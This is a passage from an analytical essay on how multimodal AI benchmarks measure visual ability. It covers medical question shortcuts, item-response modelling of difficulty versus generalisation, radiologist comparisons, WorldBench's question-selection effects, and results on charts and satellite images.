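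These percentages exaggerate the problem because they include lucky guesses. The team's version of VQA-RAD has only yes-or-no questions, so a model that scored 70% with images would keep 71% of its accuracy by guessing at random without them. On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of expert medical questions with five options each, GPT-5.1 scored 65.5% with images and 43.9% without them, keeping 67% of its accuracy. Random guessing would score 20%, and subtracting that from both scores lowers the share kept to about 52%.

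Asadi and colleagues also say that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy gained by adding them. Counts elsewhere in their paper do not fit this claim for Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 32.1% without images and 68.8% with them on the microscopy benchmark MicroVQA, a gain of 36.7 points.

In their most striking result, a small language model that cannot process images beat all the leading multimodal models on ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. They had trained it on more than half a million of the benchmark's public questions, with the pictures removed, and then tested it on unseen ones. The radiologists had no such training. The result shows that the wording of the questions reveals so much about the answers that a high score does not prove a model can read X-rays, though it does not show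 that the leading models ignore the images.

The obvious remedy is to remove the questions that models can answer without the image. Asadi and colleagues did this on three benchmarks. They dropped every question that any of three models had answered correctly from the text alone, which left about a quarter of the questions.

| Benchmark | Questions before and after | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
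|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (general) | 1,730 → 428 | 76.0 → 67.1 | 68.0 → 68.2 | 81.0 → 72.8 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medical) | 2,000 → 514 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 77.8 → 52.3 |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 1,042 → 240 | 61.5 → 15.4 | 63.5 → 22.1 | 68.8 → 23.2 |

Accuracy fell far more on the two medical and biological benchmarks than on the general one. But the filter is too harsh for the remaining scores to measure true visual ability, and the team warns against treating them as absolute. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of questions, so the filter also removes many sound questions. Many of the questions that remain have wording that points to a wrong answer, which may be why GPT-5.1 scored below the 20% expected from guessing on MicroVQA.

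Only GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places, and they did so on two of the three benchmarks. Their scores were almost equal at the start on one of these and at the end on the other. Gemini 3 Pro came first throughout.

MMBU seems to have less of this problem. D'Cunha and colleagues tested five open models with and without images. Without images, the models' average score on closed questions fell from 0.351 to 0.182, close to the 0.180 expected from random guessing, though three of the five still did slightly better than chance. The test used an older set-up and included no commercial models, which may be better at finding clues in text. Still, writing questions about what is visible, without naming diseases, appears to remove most of the shortcuts that these models can use.

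### Differences within medicine

A model's performance can vary between kinds of medical image. Choi and colleagues' benchmark has 1,534 questions from the Korean exams of 2012 to 2023, with images in nine categories. The average score across 51 models ranged from 50.5% on fetal heart tracings to 59.0% on MRI and slightly more on photographs and diagrams. That spread is modest, but individual models varied more. Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, the best open model, scored 71.7% on fetal heart tracings and 95.3% on blood smears. Each of those categories has only about 50 images, so the figures are uncertain.

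An exam for doctors also leaves out images that medical researchers use. The Korean exam, for example, has no category for electron microscopy, on which D'Cunha and colleagues found generally lower scores than on MRI or light microscopy. They caution that these differences do not show whether missing training data is the cause.

Clinicians also found that medical benchmarks differ widely in what they demand. Gu and colleagues had three board-certified clinicians rate each benchmark on ten scales, including how much reasoning it requires and how closely one must look at the image. They rated the NEJM questions high on both reasoning and visual difficulty. The JAMA questions required reasoning but mostly not the image, the VQA-RAD questions required the image but little reasoning, and the OmniMedVQA questions required little of either. Of the five benchmarks, GPT-5 scored highest on OmniMedVQA,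 so a suite with only that medical benchmark would give it a high score in medicine based on the least demanding questions.

### Models and radiologists on the same images

A model's accuracy is easier to interpret when specialists have been tested on the same images. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), which has 50 deliberately difficult cases, board-certified radiologists correctly diagnosed 83%, trainees 45% and GPT-5, the best model, 30%. Gemini 3 Pro overtook the trainees soon afterwards with 51%, according to *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, published by the test's developer, the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India.

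The benchmark's second version has 200 cases and compares 16 models with a panel of radiologists. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model and came close to the radiologists. But the main score also depends on confidence. A confident correct diagnosis earns full points, a confident wrong one loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

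This rule can rank a less accurate model above a more accurate one. The maximum is ten points per case. A model that answers 200 cases with full confidence, getting 120 right and 80 wrong, earns 400 points. One that gets 100 right and abstains on the other 100 earns 1,000. Several models lost points this way, especially open models and those with medical training, which attempted nearly every case. An ordinary multiple-choice test would not have revealed the problem, because it gives no credit for abstaining.

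Both versions pick hard cases, so they don't show how models or radiologists would perform in routine work. Radiologists also read whole examinations, often with many images of one patient, whereas most benchmark questions show one or two. In *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging*, Hollon (2026) tested models on complete brain examinations. Neuro-VL, trained on nearly a million studies from routine care, outperformed leading general models at diagnosing, locating and describing abnormalities. Hollon argues that general models lack the private clinical images they would need to become experts.

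### What depth costs and what it leaves out

Building such a benchmark takes a lot of work. D'Cunha and colleagues found more than 1,200 candidate datasets, and people had to check their labels, licences and files. *CLIMB*, a similar effort by Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) that included Paul Pu Liang of the HEMM team, brings together 44 clinical datasets and 4.51 million patient samples, including heart and brain recordings as well as images. Few teams could repeat this work for every field in a general suite.

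Size does not guarantee good labels either. MMBU's labels come from 410 separate projects, and only two of its eight annotators had a background in pathology or surgery. The others were engineers and informaticians with one to five years of experience. The instructions for marking open answers are also strict about details such as severity, the side of the body and how specific the diagnosis is, so a vague but medically reasonable answer can count as wrong. In the later evaluation, Claude Sonnet 5 did this marking, and it might have favoured other Claude models. So Opus 5.5's mean of 0.453 does not imply that it misreads more than half of all medical images.

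A purely medical benchmark also cannot show that medicine is harder for models than other fields, because it tests no other fields. HEMM allows that comparison by reporting a low average for health alongside an average for everyday images, but these two averages alone cannot show whether models generalise poorly to health or the health questions are harder.

A general suite could get some of the benefit of depth by drawing the same number of questions from more datasets. Suppose it has room for 400 medical questions, and GPT-5's five scores are a fair guide to how much datasets differ. The standard error of the average is about 6.6 points with 100 questions from each of four datasets, but about 2.2 points with one question from each of 400. A team could draw such a sample from MMBU, which records the source and imaging method of every question. The average would be much more reliable, but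 there would be too few questions on each imaging method to show where in medicine a model fails.

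## Whether low domain scores show poor generalisation or harder questions

HEMM's low scores in health, science and HCI could mean that abilities learned on everyday images do not carry over to these domains. They could also mean that the questions were harder, in which case equally hard questions about photographs would have produced the same low scores with less effort. The scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right, because a weakness shared by all models in a domain would lower scores in the same way as harder questions.

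### What else can lower a score

Apart from poor transfer, at least five things can lower a model's score in a domain:

- **Harder questions.** Counting the hats in a crowd is harder than counting them in a portrait, although both are everyday photographs.
- **Required knowledge.** A model may notice a scar on a pathology slide but not know its name.
- **More answer options.** Random guessing scores 50% on yes-or-no questions but only 20% when there are five options.
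- **Strict scoring.** A box around the right object can fail because it is too far off-centre.
- **Bad labels.** If a tenth of the reference answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores only about 90%.

Whether missing knowledge counts as poor generalisation depends on what the benchmark is for. A hospital cares that the model fails on slides, whatever the reason. A researcher testing whether visual ability carries over would want to exclude failures that come only from not knowing a disease's name.

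Bad labels are easy to mistake for difficulty because both make every model fail. In ImageNet's validation set, which people have relabelled twice, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, examined the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers got wrong. Of those with a clear verdict, 61% had a wrong label and 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. Only 11% were correctly labelled images of a single object, the kind someone building a hard benchmark would want. The pattern may differ for medical labels, but a domain where every model often fails is a good place to look for labelling errors.

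The number of answer options is the easiest of the five to adjust for. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share *q* of the questions and guesses the rest at random, with a chance *c* of being right. Its score is then *p* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*q*, which rearranges to

*q* = (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

Corrected for guessing, a score of 60% on yes-or-no questions becomes (0.6 − 0.5)/0.5, or 20%. A score of 50% on questions with five options becomes (0.5 − 0.2)/0.8, or 37.5%, so the lower raw score reflects more knowledge. The score expected from guessing can vary widely even within one benchmark. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, built the same allowance for guessing into a model of 19 reasoning tasks with between 2 and 19 options, where chance ranged from 50% to about 5%.

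The correction assumes that a model either can answer a question or guesses evenly among all the options. A model that can rule out three of five options will guess right half the time, so the correction will overstate how many questions it can answer. The correction also does not work for HEMM's scaled scores, which are not percentages of correct answers.

### Why model scores cannot separate the two

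An item response model explains each answer by the ability of the model tested and the difficulty of the question. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, use the simplest version, in which

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *θ* − *b*.

Here *p* is the probability of a correct answer, *θ* is the model's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty. The left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct answer. Log-odds of 0, 1 and 2 correspond to probabilities of 50%, 73% and 88%. A question's difficulty depends on how many models fail it and which ones, so it is relative to the models in the study.

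A domain's average score also depends on the mix of easy and hard questions. A model with an ability of 1 correctly answers 73% of questions with a difficulty of 0 and 27% of those with a difficulty of 2. It scores 62% on a test with three easy questions for every hard one, and 38% if the proportions are reversed. Sun and colleagues estimated question difficulties for 25 benchmarks, including medical ones, and found that 10 had a noticeably uneven spread. Two tests of the same field could therefore give one model very different scores even if they measure the same ability.

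The same formula shows why it is hard to tell whether low domain scores come from poor generalisation or harder questions. In an invented example where two models answer questions about photographs and slides, both explanations predict identical scores.

| Explanation | Model | Ability: photographs | Ability: slides | Difficulty: photographs | Difficulty: slides | Score: photographs | Score: slides |
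|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor generalisation | A | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 88% | 62% |
| Poor generalisation | B | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 73% | 38% |
| Harder questions | A | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 88% | 62% |
| Harder questions | B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 73% | 38% |

If every model's ability *θ* is lower by the same amount *w* in a domain, the log-odds of a correct answer to a question of difficulty *b* are (*θ* − *w*) − *b*, which equals *θ* − (*b* + *w*). The shared weakness therefore has the same effect on scores as questions that are harder by *w*. Testing more models or adding more slides of the same kind would not distinguish the two.

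Ho and colleagues had a related problem when they put 38 benchmarks on one scale. Adding the same constant to every capability and every difficulty left their predicted scores unchanged, so they set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero. This makes results comparable between fits, but the zero point is only a convention. Their formula also gives each model a single capability for all benchmarks, so it counts any weakness that all models share as benchmark difficulty.

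More detailed versions of item response theory have the same limitation. *Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory* (2026) splits model ability and question difficulty into image-only, text-only and combined parts, using 24 models and three benchmarks. This can help identify questions that models can answer from the text alone. But if all 24 models were equally bad at reading a certain kind of image, we could not tell from the scores alone whether the images were hard or the models were weak.

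Comparing models' scores can show that one is unusually weak in a domain. If a model C matched A's 88% on photographs but scored only 38% on slides, it would be one unit of ability behind A on slides. Both answered the same questions, so difficulty cannot explain the gap. A real case is GeoBench, where several Claude models scored below Ho and colleagues' predictions. The comparison is still relative, because C may be ordinary and A unusually good after training on many slides.

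A difference in difficulty between subjects does not mean that they test separate abilities either. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) compared 29 models on part of Humanity's Last Exam and found that some subjects were harder than others. It points out that the subjects could still depend on one underlying ability if the same models tend to do well in all of them.

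### Comparing models with trained people

Human scores can provide the missing baseline. If specialists also do worse on the slides than on the photographs, the slides are probably harder. If only the models do worse, poor generalisation becomes more likely.

Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test and attributed classifiers' lower accuracy on it to slightly harder images. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, later had five trained people classify images from both tests, with new annotations that allowed several correct labels per image. The people were equally accurate on both tests, but every model did worse on the new one. On the 590 classes that are objects, people beat the best model by 4% on the original test and 10% on the new one. The new images were evidently no harder for people, though they might still be harder in some way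 that affects only models.

Comparisons between models and people depend on how well the people are trained. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), someone who had practised on 500 images misclassified 5.1% of the test images, while someone who had practised on only 100 misclassified 12.0%. GoogLeNet, that year's winning network, misclassified 5.8% of the second person's images. If that person had been the only one tested, the network would have looked far better than people. Similarly, Gemini 3 Pro beat the trainees but not the board-certified radiologists on the first version of Radiology's Last Exam.

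Comparing two domains is also difficult because the people tested need to be equally expert in both. Almost every adult has decades of practice with everyday scenes, while even a good pathologist has had less practice with slides.

The choice of scale can also change the conclusion. For example, a model might score 80% on photographs and 60% on slides, while experts score 95% and 75%.

| | Photographs | Slides | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
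|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 80% | 60% | 20 | 0.98 |
| Experts | 95% | 75% | 20 | 1.85 |

The model and the experts both lose 20 percentage points, which suggests that the slides are harder for everyone and that the model has no particular weakness there. In log-odds, however, the experts lose 1.85 units, almost twice as much as the model. If the slides were that much harder for the model too, it would have scored only 39%, so its 60% suggests that it is relatively good at slides. The error rates support the same conclusion, since the model's doubles from 20% to 40% while the experts' rises fivefold, from 5% to 25%.

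Now suppose the model had scored 40% on slides. Its log-odds would have fallen by 1.79, slightly less than the experts' 1.85, which suggests that harder questions explain the whole drop. In percentage points, the drop would look like poor generalisation, because the model would have lost 40 points and the experts 20.

Log-odds are the natural scale for an item response model and allow for the fact that scores cannot exceed 100%, but near 100% a small change in score changes them a lot. If the experts had scored 97% on photographs instead of 95%, their gap would have been 2.38, and a few bad labels could account for those two percentage points. The calculation also assumes that questions in both domains separate strong from weak test-takers equally sharply. In the study of Humanity's Last Exam, the typical sharpness was 2.63 in computer science and 0.77 in engineering. If the slide questions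 separated test-takers less than half as sharply as the photograph questions, the model could be equally far behind the experts in ability in both domains and still produce the scores in the table.

Percentage points need none of these assumptions, and they matter to a hospital counting errors. But they measure transfer poorly, because a fall from 95% to 75% may not reflect the same change in difficulty as a fall from 60% to 40%. It is safer to report both scales and to be confident only in conclusions that hold on both.

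### Matching questions and rating their demands

A more direct approach could use the same task, number of options and scoring rule for photographs and slides, so that only the domain differs. HEMM comes closest to this with its captioning tasks, where the score gap between screens and photographs was much smaller than the gap between the full domain averages.

Questions that match in form can still differ in difficulty. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for testing models on unfamiliar data, gives the example of finding wheat heads in photographs of fields. The task is the same in Europe and North America, but wheat grows more densely in some regions, which makes the heads harder to tell apart.

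Matching questions by wording does not rule out harder questions as the cause of a low domain score, because the same feature can affect difficulty in one field and not in another. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) estimated the difficulty of 14,042 text questions from the answers of 1,000 language models. In science, technology and mathematics, questions with a higher proportion of named entities, such as people and places, were harder, but that proportion made no difference in other subjects.

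Another option is to rate what each question demands. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) proposes rating questions and models on the same set of scales, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science. If a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the method predicts that the model will fail because its second ability is too low. Applied to images, this could help show whether low scores come from poor generalisation or harder questions. A model that answers demanding questions about photographs but fails equally or less demanding ones about slides probably generalises poorly.

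Such ratings do not yet exist for the domains in dispute. According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), the first set covers 16,108 text-only questions from 20 benchmarks, rated on 18 scales. *Scales++* (2025) reports that GPT-4o assigned the ratings, which range from 0 to 5.

Language models may not judge difficulty well. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) tested several models on questions from a large reading and writing exam. All struggled to identify the hard questions, and GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate difficulty. Rating a question's demands is not quite the same as rating its difficulty, but a model that underestimates difficulty could also underestimate demands.

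The text of a question may also reveal little about its difficulty. Paquin and Jain predicted difficulty from a language model's representation of each question and its options, which explained only about 13% of the variation. The subject alone explained about 14%. They conclude that no method could recover most of a question's difficulty from its text. Their evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because they used a small model without training it for the task, but it does suggest that difficulty ratings need checking against real answers. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) bases its estimates for each question on both the question's structure and models' answers.

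Difficulty ratings also don't determine what counts as generalisation, because the same failure can be classified differently depending on what the ratings cover. A model's failure on a medical slide counts as the result of a hard question if the slide gets a high rating for medical knowledge, but as poor generalisation if the rating covers only what is visible.

### Changing the training instead of the questions

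The cleanest way to control for question difficulty is to train only one of two models on the domain and compare them on the same questions. The difficulty term *b* in the item response formula is then the same for both, so any difference in their scores comes from ability. *WILDS* did this for several datasets. It trained one model only on the original data and another on a mixture that included data from the target domain, and gave both the same test.

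Training on the mixture raised accuracy on the unfamiliar wheat fields from 49.6% to 63.3%. Accuracy on satellite images rose from 32.3% to 48.6% in the worst region, and accuracy on microscope images of cells rose from 29.9% to 39.8%. Harder images cannot explain these differences, though they can explain why the better model still got most of the cell images wrong.

The same check can also suggest that poor generalisation is not the cause of low scores. *WILDS* trained a model on records of people whom New York police had stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon, to predict who had one. The model's performance varied greatly between racial groups and locations. Training specifically on the groups and places with the worst results did not reduce the differences, so unfamiliar data could not be the cause. *WILDS* suggests that the records may have been noisier for some groups, possibly because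 of biased policing.

Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026) give a medical example in *KEPO*. Their training method, also called KEPO, rewards a small model for correct answers and has a larger model guide it, including with hints when all the small model's attempts fail. They trained Qwen3-VL-2B on 600 questions about MRI scans from OmniMedVQA, then tested it on 300 new MRI questions and 300 questions for each of seven other imaging methods: CT, X-ray, ultrasound, skin photographs, photographs of the retina, optical scans of the eye and microscopy.

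They also tested the original model on the same questions, so scores can be compared before and after training. KEPO's model writes out its reasoning before it answers, while the model with plain fine-tuning answers directly, so each row compares a trained model with the original answering in the same way.

| Training on MRI | MRI before | MRI after | Other seven before | Other seven after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
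| KEPO | 64.0% | 96.0% | 68.0% | 78.0% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 61.3% | 85.3% | 70.6% | 67.6% |

The gap between MRI and the other seven image types appeared during training. The original model did slightly worse on MRI, so harder images can't be the main explanation for the lower final scores on the other seven. With KEPO, the model gained 32 points on MRI and 10 on the rest, so about a third of the improvement carried over, or about a fifth when measured in log-odds. With plain fine-tuning, none carried over on average.

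KEPO scored lowest on CT, at 62.0%, but the original model had scored only 50.3% there, so CT improved slightly more than the average of the seven imaging methods. The low final score is therefore not evidence that learning from MRI transferred especially badly to CT. Most of the decline after plain fine-tuning came from ultrasound, which fell by 18 points, while the other six methods fell by half a point on average.

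Some of KEPO's apparent transfer may come from better reasoning in general. The original model did worse on the other seven imaging methods when it reasoned in writing (68.0%) than when it answered directly (70.6%). The gain is 7.4 points when measured against the higher figure. Part of the MRI gain may come from learning how this dataset words its questions, which would make transfer between kinds of image look worse than it is. This is plausible because clinicians rated OmniMedVQA as requiring little reasoning or close inspection of the image.

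The experiment also tested transfer only within medicine, using one small model and one benchmark, so it cannot show how well skills learned on photographs carry over to MRI. The original model had probably seen many kinds of medical images before the experiment. Controlled shifts require control over the training data, which outsiders do not have for commercial models. Such tests can show that training on one domain carries over only partly to another, but not how much of HEMM's gap results from this.

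### A benchmark that reverses HEMM's order

WorldBench, by Yin and colleagues, seems to contradict HEMM. They chose its images for visual variety, covering concepts from crabs and comedy shows to shopping-cart pages and supply-and-demand curves. They took most of the images from search engines and preferred busy scenes to close-ups of single objects. Twelve volunteers made a total of 360 comparisons between panels of 100 images from different benchmarks, and rated WorldBench the most varied overall.

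The table shows the scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 15 models, and the average scores of all 15, calculated from the published results.

| Domain | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Average of 15 models |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, charts and tables | 73.8 | 56.7 |
| Digital world, such as webpages | 71.4 | 55.4 |
| Academics | 64.0 | 53.4 |
| Agents (robotics, games and web tasks) | 62.0 | 54.5 |
| Living things | 62.0 | 49.5 |
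| Scenes | 61.4 | 49.5 |
| Objects | 60.7 | 51.3 |

In HEMM, everyday images were among the easiest, while science and screens were among the hardest. In WorldBench, by contrast, living things, scenes and objects have the lowest averages. WorldBench has no separate health domain. Its questions all have four options, so guessing does not explain the order of the domains. Correcting for chance widens the gap between Gemini's scores on documents and scenes, which become 65.1 and 48.5.

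For each image, an annotator drafted a question, tried it on three or four leading models and revised it until at least one of them failed. This process removes much of the natural difference in difficulty between domains, so the scores can't show that everyday images have become harder for models than specialist ones.

Suppose four models make mistakes independently, and each correctly answers 90% of draft questions about scenes but only 60% of those about documents. If the annotators keep only questions that at least one model fails, each model's accuracy on the remaining questions is 71% for scenes and 54% for documents, so selection alone reduces the gap from 30 points to 17.

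Yin and colleagues' annotators could go further, because they rewrote questions instead of discarding them. For one everyday picture, they ended up with a question few people would ask about a pair of shoes, "What is the orientation of the longest scratch on the crocs?" If models could answer most simple questions about scenes, the annotators would have needed to look for such details more often in scenes than in documents, which could have reversed the order of the domains. The domain labels also describe the images, and a question did not have to be about the concept for which the team chose its image.

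The models used for selection also changed. At least one model from a group that included GPT-5 Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Flash had to fail each of the first 673 questions, while the last 542 were tested on newer models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro itself. The published breakdown does not show how many questions from each group fall in each domain. If the team wrote more of the scene questions late in the project, that alone could have made them harder.

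Selecting questions that models fail also tends to select mislabelled ones. In Guo's ImageNet study, keeping only the images that one standard classifier got wrong raised the share of wrong labels from 11.1% to 28%. Yin and colleagues reviewed every question several times, had outside volunteers audit 100 of them and used Claude Code to look for similar problems in the rest, but they do not report how many errors remained. They describe the questions as intuitive for humans but give no human scores, so readers cannot tell whether people would also do worse on scenes than on documents.

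WorldBench can still reveal unusual weaknesses in individual models. GLM-4.6V, an open model, scored 47.8 on living things, less than two points below average. It scored 38.7 on the digital world, almost 17 points below average. Every model answered the same questions, so harder questions alone do not easily explain why GLM-4.6V fell so far behind on the digital world.

WorldBench's 0.94 average correlation with MMMU, MMStar and MMT-Bench is less informative than it looks. It is a Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line and does not directly compare ranks. It covers only the six models the team lists as run on its own computers. With so few models, a single correlation of 0.94 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.5 to 0.99. The models' WorldBench scores also range from 34.6% to 56.6%, and such a wide spread in ability tends to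 raise correlations.

Yin and colleagues emphasise that 0.94 was the lowest average correlation among the four benchmarks, and take this as a sign that visual variety adds a different dimension. But 0.94 is still very high. It should have been lower if varied images had exposed serious weaknesses in only some of the six models. Either a weakness shared by all six or harder questions would have left it high.

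## How current models do on science figures, satellite images, screens and memes

HEMM tested models from 2023 and early 2024. The best models of late 2026 are far better at reading charts and using computers, and on several tests they score higher than people did. But most of these tests use different tasks from HEMM's, so they do not show directly whether the gap HEMM found has closed.

There is much less evidence on satellite images and memes, and developers seem to pay them less attention. Anthropic's June 2026 system card, which reports its tests of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, includes no satellite-image or meme tasks among its multimodal benchmarks. Neither does Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for their September successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

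HEMM's gap was between specialist and everyday images, so current results on everyday images matter too. Blueprint-Bench 2 gives a model about 20 photographs of the inside of a flat and asks for a floor plan. On a scale where random plans average 0 and a perfect plan gets 100, Fable 5 scored 38.6 and people scored 58.6. A model can now beat experts at reading figures from biology papers and still do worse than people at this task, which uses ordinary photographs but is hard because the model must work out how the rooms connect.

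### Science figures

Unlike a photograph, a chart shows data by convention. The reader has to find the right axis, match a line to its label and estimate values that may not be printed. Small errors also matter more in a chart. A model can misjudge a dog's position by a few centimetres and still describe the photograph correctly, but if it reads a curve one gridline too low, it gets the number wrong.

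CharXiv tests how well models understand charts, using 2,323 charts from research papers in eight disciplines. Its easier questions ask about basic elements of a chart, and its reasoning questions require combining several of them. In 2024, GPT-4o answered 47.1% of the reasoning questions correctly and people answered 80.5%. By June 2026, Mythos 5 answered 88.9% correctly. Anthropic marked the answers with a different model from the one used in 2024, but that is unlikely to explain a rise of more than 40 points.

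LAB-Bench FigQA is a set of questions about complicated figures from biology papers. Mythos 5 scored 88.9% on it. *Section 6*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of an earlier model, gives the expert human score as 77.0%. The comparison is approximate because Anthropic used 181 public questions and took the human score from the original study.

The table shows how Claude models did on four tests of figures, with and without tools. The tools let a model crop the image and analyse it with code.

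| Benchmark | Model | Without tools | With tools | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CharXiv, reasoning questions | Mythos 5 | 88.9% | 93.5% | 80.5% |
| LAB-Bench FigQA | Mythos 5 | 88.9% | 90.7% | 77.0% |
| ChartMuseum | Mythos 5 | 85.9% | 93.2% | – |
| Chartography | Fable 5.1 | 42.6% | 86.2% | – |

A high score on public chart questions does not guarantee an equally high score on new ones. The best score on the public version of CharXiv is 95.3%, according to Mercor, a company that evaluates AI models. On Mercor's extended version, GPT-5.5 dropped from 94.6% to 82.7%, and three other models that had scored between 92% and 94% dropped to about 83%. The new questions may be harder, or the models may have seen some of the public material in training, but the drop alone is not enough to tell which.

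CharXiv and similar tests may also not cover the charts that specialists use. Surge AI, a company that makes data and tests for AI developers, argues that these tests consist mainly of familiar bar, line, pie and scatter charts. Its own benchmark, Chartography, has 100 tasks written by people who read charts professionally. The charts include survival curves, wind roses (circular charts of wind speed and direction) and Sankey diagrams, in which the width of a band shows the size of a flow.

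In one task, the model has to use a chart to find the minimum width of the bed of stones that prevents erosion at a drainage pipe's outlet. The pipe is 48 inches across and carries 73 cubic feet of water a second. The answer is 30 feet, and anything from 29 to 31 counts as correct. The experts set a separate range for each chart because some charts can be read much more precisely than others.

Some tasks are difficult because they require professional knowledge. In one erosion task, the flow was below the range plotted for that pipe. Engineers would use the lowest plotted value, but most models extended the curve beyond the chart. Other errors were purely visual. In one Sankey diagram, every model found the largest flow into a sector and missed three thinner ones beside it. No model used the gridlines that help people read three-dimensional plots.

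With tools, Fable 5.1's score rose from 42.6% to 86.2%, recovering about three-quarters of the marks it had lost without them. Cropping an image cannot teach a model a rule of drainage engineering, so most of those losses probably came from misreading or miscalculating rather than missing knowledge. Longer reasoning does not reliably correct a misreading. Surge AI found that models often kept an incorrect reading through a long chain of otherwise sound reasoning.

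Chartography also shows how quickly such results go out of date. The best model scored 45% when Surge AI published its first results. In the November 2026 table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, Fable 5.2 scored 73.4% without tools, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 72.5% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 71.0%. With only 100 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so these scores don't reliably rank the three models. Surge AI has also published all the tasks, so some models may have trained on them. Scores for the same model can also vary slightly between reports, as with Fable 5.1, which has 44.8% in the November table and 42.6% in the September card.

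*M2-Verify* (Ansari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of 469,264 claims about figures in scientific papers. A model has to decide whether the figure and its caption support each claim. One claim is that a speech-recognition system repeats the same block six times, while the diagram shows twelve. The model has to know how such diagrams mark repetition and then check the number.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B did best of the models tested on general science, getting 70.4% right. The models did markedly worse in mathematics and physics. They were mostly small, and the only two from OpenAI were "mini" versions, so these results are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. AI models wrote the claims, both true and false, and experts who saw a sample with the intended answers agreed with 79.2% of those on general science. A perfect reader might therefore score only about 80% on that subject.

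A chart's labels and colours are chosen to communicate something, while a micrograph of a cell may have no text at all, so a model's skill with charts is weak evidence that it can read micrographs. Scores on the microscopy benchmark MicroVQA are also weak evidence of this, because Asadi and colleagues found that models answered many of its questions correctly without the images.

HEMM's science domain had no chart benchmark either. Its hardest tasks were identifying species from photographs and transcribing hand-drawn molecules, and a model could read every chart in CharXiv and still fail at both. The new results refute any general claim that models are bad at scientific images, but they don't show how well models do those two tasks.

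A low score on a science benchmark may also reflect a company's safety policy. Fable 5 did worse than Mythos 5 on LAB-Bench FigQA, although they are the same model, because Fable's safety filters flagged some of the biology figures. A researcher who could test only Fable might have mistaken the lower score for a weakness in reading biology figures.

### Satellite images

Satellite images are usually taken from directly above, so they have no horizon or natural "up", and familiar objects look different from how they do in ordinary photographs. A tree looks like a rough circle, and a tall building may be easier to recognise from its shadow than from its roof. A model that learned what churches look like from the street has to recognise them by their outline from above.

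Scale varies far more in overhead images than in ordinary photographs. In UC Merced, one of HEMM's land-use datasets, each pixel covers about 30 centimetres of ground, so a car 4.5 metres long spans 15 pixels. EuroSAT uses images from the Sentinel-2 satellites, in which each pixel covers at least 10 metres, so the same car would be less than half a pixel long. At that scale, a model cannot recognise a car park by its cars and has to rely on texture, colour and surroundings.

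Many satellites also record light that people cannot see. Healthy plants absorb red light and reflect a great deal of near-infrared light, so a standard measure of vegetation is

NDVI = (near-infrared − red) / (near-infrared + red).

A field of crops that reflects 50% of near-infrared light and 5% of red light has a normalised difference vegetation index (NDVI) of 0.82. Bare soil that reflects 30% and 20% has an NDVI of 0.20. Artificial turf can look as green as living grass in a colour image but reflects much less near-infrared light. A model that accepts only ordinary colour images misses this difference unless someone converts the infrared data into visible colours. HEMM's two land-use sets contain only ordinary colour images, so HEMM never tested whether models can use near-infrared data.

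HEMM has models sort satellite images by land use, which is only a small part of what analysts do with satellite data. The task can also be too easy, as it was for the trained classifiers on EuroSAT. It may not have been especially hard for the models HEMM tested either, because the species and molecule tasks seem to account for much of their low science average.

Location can matter as much as the type of image, which is why *WILDS* measures accuracy in the region where a model does worst in its satellite test. A strong benchmark would report results by region as well as by task. A model might recognise schools in Europe but miss them in Africa, and an overall average would hide that.

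Finding objects in an image is harder than classifying the whole image. Gare and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on finding objects, and it did about as well on aerial images as on most other kinds, which is some evidence against a special weakness with overhead views. However, aerial images include drone and aircraft pictures, which often show far more detail than satellite images, and Gemini 3 Pro is no longer Google's newest model. These results don't establish whether today's best models read satellite images as well as they read photographs.

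### Screens

A general impression of the screen is often enough for HEMM's two HCI tasks, which are sorting phone screens by design topic and describing each one in a sentence. Using a computer also requires finding a particular control, clicking it, noticing what changed and deciding what to do next.

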